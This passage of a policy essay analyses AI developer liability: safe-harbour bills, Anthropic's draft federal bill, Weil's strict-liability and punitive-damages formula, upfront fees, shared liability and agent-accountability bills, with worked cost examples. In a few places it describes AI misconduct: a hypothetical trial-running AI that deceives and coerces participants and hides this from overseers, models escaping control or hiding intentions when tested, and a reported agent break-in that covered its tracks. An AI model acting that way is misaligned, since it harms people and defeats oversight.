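The fourth claim, that legislators can make protection conditional, is true of any statute they write, so what matters is which condition they choose. The table shows results for the developer in the running example under an unclear negligence standard, in both the flat legal climate (where extra care barely improves its odds in court) and the steep one (where extra care improves them sharply). It compares these with the results of offering the developer complete protection from lawsuits over the accident.

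| Legal position | Safety spending | Developer's expected cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, flat climate | $20m | $55m | $120m |
| No protection, steep climate | $70m | $74.5m | $115m |
| Protection for publishing a $1m report | $0 | $1m | $201m |
| Protection for a verified $20m programme | $20m | $20m | $120m |
| Protection for a verified $50m programme | $50m | $50m | **$100m** |

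The developer would accept any of the three offers, because each costs it less than going without protection. If protection depends only on a report, the developer pays only for the report. If protection depends on the $50 million programme and someone checks compliance, the developer spends the right amount in either liability climate. This is negligence law without the uncertainty, so it has the usual weaknesses of a clear standard.

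Imperfect checking can still deter cheating. Suppose a developer secretly runs the $20 million programme and has an accident. If somebody discovers the shortfall, the developer loses its protection and pays for all the harm. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of discovery is at least 30%. For a developer with only $4 billion to lose, the chance has to be at least 75%.

A voluntary scheme also has to attract developers. In the flat climate, the $50 million offer saves the developer only $5 million, so it would stay out if certification cost more than that. A developer with $1 billion to lose would stay out even if certification were free, because it expects to pay at most $20 million if it spends nothing on safety, less than the $50 million it would have to spend to qualify. Because immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes, the developers that lawsuits deter least have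 the least reason to join, and only a compulsory rule would cover them.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to seek certification from one of these organisations, which would then audit them every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort suits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

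A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people. It would also remain subject to consumer protection law, civil rights law and other statutes, and it would lose its immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer that was merely careless would keep its immunity in court, so the certifier would have to catch ordinary carelessness. The certifier could withdraw certification from a developer that broke its standards.

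In a federal version, the commission might include the heads of technical agencies and members appointed by Congress and the president. It would review each certifier's licence periodically and could revoke it for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. It wouldn't have broad power to make rules. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly because he thinks a single government regulator would be slow to adopt new technology and vulnerable to lobbying by industries that AI threatens.

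Competition could also reward the certifier with the weakest requirements. To counter this, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their immunity. A developer could then lose its immunity because its certifier failed to prevent another client's disaster, so it has a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. This gives developers a stake in one another's safety, as the shared charge does for nuclear reactor operators.

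Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument, which may make it hard to use. There are so few frontier developers that one certifier might cover half the industry, and the commission would then have to expose careful companies to lawsuits to punish a careless one. Ball also does not say whether losing protection would apply to harm that had already happened. If it didn't, a developer that caused a disaster could keep its immunity for it unless a court found gross negligence or worse.

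Staffing the certifiers is also difficult, because many of the people able to judge a frontier model have worked for a developer and may own its shares. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff from the industry.

He also offers a weaker version, in which immunity would cover only accidents below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, a court would either presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise, or apply ordinary liability. Ordinary liability would do much more to preserve the incentive to prevent catastrophes.

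### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a 2026 bill, would protect developers only from the largest claims. It applied to "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on the model would be liable for such harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

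The threshold could have given developers a reason not to contain a disaster. Suppose an escaped model would do $10 billion of damage, and a $10 million shutdown system would limit that to $900 million. With a 0.5% chance of an accident, the system would reduce expected harm by $45.5 million. But a developer that qualified for protection would owe nothing after the $10 billion accident, whereas under strict liability it would owe $900 million after the smaller one. Installing the system would therefore raise its expected liability by $4.5 million, besides the $10 million cost.

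Ball's version with ordinary liability above $500 million would create the opposite incentive. If the accident involved a customer's misuse, a certified developer that could limit the damage to $400 million would cut its expected liability from $50 million to zero.

SB 3444 required slightly more than publication, because the developer also had to have followed its protocol before releasing the model. But the developer wrote the protocol itself and could redact trade secrets. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and state whether it would use outside assessors, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. The safest way for a developer to keep its immunity was therefore to promise little. Fines for breaking one's own safety framework create the same incentive.

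A developer with a similar protocol could qualify in other ways, such as by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, though the protection wouldn't have depended on what the agency found. A developer could also skip both the protocol and the report if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Two legal scholars criticised the bill in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior said that proving a developer had acted intentionally would be very hard, and that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on fault. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to widen developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for very little.

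The bill never came to a recorded vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on February 4, the Senate extended its committee deadline three times, and it returned to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which relies on audits and fines. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but this does not take away the rights they already have.

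### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It covers cases in which a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI product and a client suffers harm. The developer would be immune from the client's lawsuit if it had published technical information about the model and told professionals about the model's known failures. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection.

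Disclosure is a more sensible condition in the RISE Act than in SB 3444. A doctor who knows that a model often misreads a certain kind of scan can check those scans herself, and she has a reason to, because she remains liable for malpractice. The public, by contrast, can't use a safety report to protect itself from an escaped computer worm. Even so, the RISE Act would weaken the developer's incentive to fix a failure it had already disclosed.

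California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was closer to Ball's design. In one version, the state would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

A presumption leaves the developer some reason to go beyond the certifier's standard, because a victim might still win, but it also makes certification less attractive. If victims overcame the presumption one time in ten, a developer with the $50 million programme would expect to pay another $5 million in damages. Its total would be $55 million, the same as it pays in the flat climate without certification, so it would gain nothing by joining. Ball accepts that some developers might not take part if offered only a presumption.

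### What the developers asked for in 2026

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a shift from opposing restrictive bills to promoting an unusually permissive one. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, but the company later changed its position.

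Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis. It supported a competing bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some harms to children. In its June proposals for federal law, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. It asked instead for civil penalties that rise with a company's revenue and with repeated violations.

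The dispute reached Washington in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that they could do so without getting anything in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told them to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law and an approval process that would supersede product liability. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the developers had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for "a liability shield", and that the government would refuse.

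The developers reportedly asked for something different. Pringle writes that Amodei wanted the government to help coordinate safety standards internationally and make them legally binding, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for government guardrails. An antitrust exemption would let competitors agree to slow down together, but it wouldn't stop a victim from suing any of them. An approval process also wouldn't override product liability unless Congress wrote that into the law.

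Neither news report quotes Amodei or Altman asking for that, and Anthropic had rejected it in writing three months earlier. Bessent's accusation fits OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444 much better, although SB 3444 was a state bill. The companies may have asked for more in private.

Refusing an exemption keeps the existing incentive to avoid accidents that developers could pay for. It does little about human extinction, the danger Bessent raised, because nobody could collect damages afterward. Even much smaller disasters would cost more than the leading developers could pay.

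### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds look much like those in SB 3444 but serve a different purpose. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

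The thresholds therefore determine when officials can stop a model, not when victims can sue. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft preserves state common law on liability and that its threshold "does not absolve companies of liability". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement to attack the draft, but doesn't dispute this point in his objections to the thresholds and the blocking procedure.

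The draft would reduce other kinds of legal exposure. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

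Cimino compared the procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said that such a strong power needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that some frontier AI failures can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. His argument is strongest for the disasters that liability deters least, because damages awarded later can't make up for a failure to act in time. A developer that could lose billions of dollars in sales also has more to fear from a blocking order than from a $1 million fine.

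The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, along with their fines. According to Hashim, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims could still seek damages after a disaster.

Independent evaluators would examine developers' models, but they could certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under Ball's scheme, a lenient certifier's clients could at least lose their immunity. Anthropic's draft offers no immunity, so a lenient evaluator would do less to weaken the safety incentive that lawsuits create, but could leave the government with too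 little evidence to block a dangerous model.

An Anthropic spokesperson initially said the draft represented the company's June proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. But those proposals would override state law only in return for a rigorous federal regime, and suggested exploring licences for evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state law to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

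## Proposals to enlarge AI developers' liability

Unlike some other proposals, Anthropic's draft bill wouldn't increase what a developer owes when a model does harm, though it would let the government block some dangerous models. The most detailed of those proposals comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants developers to expect to pay for all the harm they risk, including disasters that no company could pay for. He would combine strict liability with a new use of punitive damages.

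### Strict liability for frontier models

Negligence law mostly concerns how carefully someone did something and seldom whether they should have done it at all. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

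Weil wants courts or legislators to treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so that strict liability applies.

Van der Merwe and colleagues objected that strict liability could block releases that benefit people who never pay the developer. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes.

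His reply works only if the reward depends on the release. Suppose a model needs a $50 million safety programme, is still expected to cause $50 million of harm, earns the developer $70 million and brings other people $50 million of benefits. Society gains $20 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer loses $30 million. A $30 million prize for releasing the model would cover that loss, but a research grant the developer has already received would not change its decision, because it keeps the grant whether or not it releases the model.

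### Paying before the catastrophe

Strict liability alone does little about a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of such disasters when a smaller accident reveals it.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

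Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, given what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. *CP* is the harm this plaintiff suffered. *CT* is the total harm the developer should have expected from accidents small enough to compensate.

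*EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure across all compensable accidents.

Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $500 million. It also has a 5% chance of first causing a near miss that does $20 million of harm to one company. *CT* is then 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. With only one kind of near miss, *EP* equals *EA*, so the award is

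*$500 million × ($20 million ÷ $1 million) = $10 billion*

The developer has a 5% chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected payment is $500 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. Like the traditional punitive multiplier, the formula divides the harm by the chance of having to pay.

If a developer has $10 billion to lose, halving the risk of catastrophe would normally save it only $2.5 million in expected losses. Near-miss damages would add $250 million to that saving, enough to justify a $100 million safety project.

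Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but later suggests that a court need only estimate how much harm the system has actually done. If *CT* were actual harm, the award in this example would be only $500 million and the developer's expected payment $25 million, a twentieth of the right amount. His clinical-trial example also charges the $2 billion only once, which is correct only if a near miss was certain to happen. Only the expected-harm definition achieves his aim, but it requires the court to estimate how likely the near miss was.

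When several kinds of accident are possible, *EP* and *EA* allocate more of the money to the most revealing ones. Suppose the model could also give a patient harmful medical advice, with the same 5% chance and $20 million of harm as the first accident. If *EP* is 1 for the first accident and 0.2 for the bad advice, the awards would be about $8.3 billion for the first accident and $1.7 billion for the bad advice. The developer's expected payment would still be $500 million.

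### Estimating a disaster that didn't happen

A court would have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil suggests that experts test how likely a model is to be capable of causing each kind of disaster, and how likely a capable model would be to cause it. For example, a 10% chance that the model is capable and a 0.5% chance that a capable model causes the disaster would give a 0.05% risk. The sum of these estimates would be a minimum for *N*, since experts may miss some dangers.

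These tests may become less reliable as models improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that models increasingly recognise safety tests and may hide their intentions (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is true, but a regulator can often use a less precise estimate. To require the $50 million programme, it only has to know that the programme is worth more than it costs, whereas a jury has to use its estimate to set a specific sum in damages.

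Jurors who know how the system failed may also wrongly decide in hindsight that the danger was obvious. Weil wants them to treat the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, but not as proof that a catastrophe had been likely.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil argues that jury errors are acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction and awards roughly track the risk. This works if the developer can pay every award, but otherwise the errors can lower its expected payment. Suppose a developer with $10 billion faces a 5% chance of an award, and jury error makes that award equally likely to be $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award would be $10 billion, but the developer would pay only $6 billion on average because it can't pay more than it has. Its expected payment would therefore be $300 million instead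 of $500 million.

The awards also have to fall when the developer becomes safer. If juries estimated the same risk for careful and careless developers, the awards would discourage releases without encouraging safety spending. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards would send developers a clear enough signal, and warns that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions.

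### When suppressing near misses pays

A developer might also train its models to avoid small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil designed the formula partly to prevent this. If the developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% but leaves *N* unchanged, the award rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, so the expected payment stays at $500 million.

The table shows where this protection fails. It leaves out the much smaller compensatory damages.

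| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award | Expected payment by a developer with $10bn | Expected payment by a developer with $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1bn | $500m | $500m |
| 5% | $10bn | $500m | $500m |
| 1% | $50bn | $100m | $500m |
| 0.1% | $500bn | $10m | $200m |

The smaller developer can't pay more than $10 billion, so it saves $400 million by reducing the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1%. The larger one saves nothing until the chance falls below 0.25%. Either would also save money if the court didn't notice that near misses had become rarer and kept the award at $10 billion. Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect this problem, but his formula gives developers with limited assets a reason to create it.

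Near misses may also be rare for reasons unrelated to the law. For example, a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce none. Weil estimates that punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. He said in 2024 that insurance topped out at about $10 billion, so punitive damages would cover catastrophes of up to $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

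Weil would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. As with other compulsory insurance, the effect on safety would depend on how well insurers could price the risk. Current insurance limits are far below a $50 billion award. He accepts that if near misses prove too rare, governments may need to require approval before models are released.

### What current doctrine allows

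Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs couldn't prove either in most AI cases. He argues that state courts could drop this requirement, but he prefers legislation because developers would know the rule before choosing their precautions.

A statute could remove the recklessness requirement, but it couldn't override the constitutional limit on punitive awards. The Supreme Court usually allows punitive damages of less than ten times compensation. They are 200 times compensation in the clinical trial and 500 times in the $10 billion example. At nine times compensation, the $10 billion award would shrink to $180 million, and the developer's expected payment would fall from $500 million to $9 million.

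Weil points out that some precedents allow high ratios. A statute that set out the formula would also give developers the fair notice that concerned the Court. But lower courts would take a large step by approving damages based mainly on harm that never happened. This is the most serious obstacle to his proposal in the United States, since it loses nearly all its effect if the usual ratio applies.

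### An upfront fee

Trout proposes charging developers before they train a model, so that the payment doesn't depend on a near miss or a jury. The government would survey experts, including the developers, on the probability of various disasters. It would charge each developer a fee based on the answers and cover the liability for those disasters. In the example, the developer would pay $500 million for certain.

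Developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk. To encourage honest answers, Trout would reward respondents whose answers were more common than the group had predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Part of the fee revenue would fund safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that attracted many contributors.

The fee would be much more predictable than near-miss damages, and a developer that could afford to train a frontier model could probably pay it. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. He criticises an earlier nuclear fee because it depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators little reason to take care after building the plant. But his own fee would have the same weakness unless the experts' estimates also reflected each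 developer's precautions.

### Making other developers pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a disaster left a developer owing more than it could pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman models the scheme on state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurer fails, and it resembles the retrospective charge on nuclear reactors.

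Suppose five developers share liability, and one of them has $4 billion and could cause the $10 billion accident in the running example. Under strict liability alone, that developer spends $20 million on safety. Shared liability doesn't change this directly, because the developer still loses at most $4 billion. But the other four would owe $1.5 billion each if the accident happened, so they have a reason to make that developer spend $50 million.

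| Effect of moving from the $20m programme to the $50m one | Responsible developer | Each of the other four | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety spending | $30m | $0 | $30m |
| Reduction in expected payments | $20m | $7.5m | $50m |

The responsible developer would need $10 million from the others to make the larger programme worthwhile for it. No single competitor would pay that much to save $7.5 million, and each would prefer to free ride on the others' payments. But any two could pay $5 million each and save more than they spent. If 100 other companies shared the liability equally, at least 34 would have to split the cost. A small group of AI developers could therefore overcome free riding more easily than a large one, though its members would also have to pay for inspections to check that the money was spent on safety.

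The argument for monitoring is plausible when there are few developers and they can make enforceable agreements. Friedman doesn't offer evidence that AI developers would behave this way, and the nuclear industry's experience is only partly comparable because reactor owners had more to gain from cooperating. A developer might also use safety demands to slow a competitor.

Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under antitrust law but favors an explicit exemption to be sure. That could be politically difficult. LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants to expand developers' liability, rejected an antitrust exemption at the September hearing.

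Friedman would divide the liability among developers according to their riskiness, using measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in their models and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size. A developer that bought the $50 million safety programme would use no less computing power, so its share of other developers' liability wouldn't fall.

The effect on safety spending also depends on when the other developers start paying. In Friedman's cleanest version, they pay only after the responsible developer has paid everything it can, so its incentive to be careful doesn't weaken. He also considers having them pay everything above a fixed amount, which might save a developer whose bankruptcy would make the world less safe. But if that amount were $4 billion, a developer with $10 billion would cut its safety spending from $50 million to $20 million. Friedman suggests making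 it repay the others over time, which would reduce this problem.

Sharing liability also can't raise enough money for the worst disasters. Five developers of equal size could pay at most five times as much as one. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That is about twice the combined valuations given earlier for Google, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of that value could disappear after a disaster.

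### Who is responsible for an autonomous agent?

All these proposals depend on a court holding somebody responsible. The Trump administration is relying on existing law to assign that responsibility, but that law mostly assumes that a person decided to do the harmful act.

About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, trying to steal data and cover their tracks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉安庭, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that if the published accounts said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment containing a confession.

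The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorised access. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't rely on the current Act in such a case. The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks prosecutors may have a better argument after repeated incidents, because developers could no longer say they didn't know what their agents could do.

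Civil law leaves more room for a claim. Ohm thinks that victims could sue under state tort law and that the Federal Trade Commission could act under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But Eastland reports that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the business that used its model. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen, particularly when neither the developer nor the business was careless, but a victim who can prove that the developer was careless may still win.

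California's law AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy, according to the website Humanoid Liability. They can still argue that they took ordinary care or couldn't have foreseen the harm.

Uncertainty about whether a court will hold the developer or its customer liable reduces the developer's safety spending, as does other legal uncertainty that doesn't depend on how careful the developer is. Suppose a court is equally likely to hold either one liable for the full $10 billion in damage from an accident. The developer then expects to pay $5 billion per accident and spends $20 million on safety instead of $50 million. The customer bears the other half of the risk but can't retrain the model.

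The administration has also threatened developers, but it hasn't settled the question of their liability. On October 9, its Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. Developers' September safety commitments at the White House were only "morally binding", in President Trump's words, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

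### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three main ways to settle who pays.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | For a defective or negligently designed system, a failure to warn or a broken warranty | Introduced in 2025 as S. 2937 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | For hacking by its agents if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that they could hack | Announced around October 1, 2026 |
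| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | For harm done by its agents, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft released October 7, 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, an issue that now has to be argued case by case. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue under federal law. A business that used an AI system could be liable if it modified or misused the system, but it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. That would give businesses a reason to choose developers that could pay damages.

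The Act's strict liability applies only to defects that make a system unreasonably dangerous, according to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog that is sceptical of the bill. A victim might therefore lose if the model was dangerous but the court didn't consider it defective. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, the Act would cover any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This would help earlier victims, and although it couldn't change the safety decisions that led to their injuries, it could encourage developers to repair or withdraw old models still in use.

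The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the federal hacking law. Users would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers would be liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards. According to Roll Call, Hawley originally described a test of reckless design, which would be harder for victims to meet. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, whereas LaCasse reports only plans to introduce it.

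The bill would fill the gap left by the intent requirement, but developers would still have to guess which safeguards a court would consider reasonable. Its criminal penalties could influence executives even when a disaster would cost more than their company could pay. Ohm suggested going further by letting victims of AI hacking sue under the same law and imposing strict liability when an attack causes death or serious injury.

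Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act comes closest to Weil's first proposal. It would make it easier for people who have no business dealings with the developer to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Reasonable care would be no defence, so the developer in the running example would spend $50 million on safety if it had at least $6 billion to lose.

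The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written model bills for state legislatures. One would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, which the institute describes as the rule for other extremely hazardous activities (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Another would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto smaller businesses. Voiding these contracts matters most when the smaller business couldn't pay damages, because the victim would otherwise get nothing and the developer would have little reason to prevent the harm.

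Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is changing sooner. Constantin reports that the EU's new Product Liability Directive will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. As in American product liability, an injured person will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

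The directive also bars member states from limiting what a producer owes an injured person under it. Its 1985 predecessor let them cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million.

A cap of €85 million could matter a great deal for a large AI accident. In the running example, the developer spends nothing on safety if its maximum liability is below $2 billion, so this cap would remove almost all of its incentive. Without the cap, its liability would be limited by its assets.

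Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover its losses from a break-in. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence could protect developers from claims over the dangerous behaviour that current tests are worst at finding, and it gives them less reason to pay for research into better tests.
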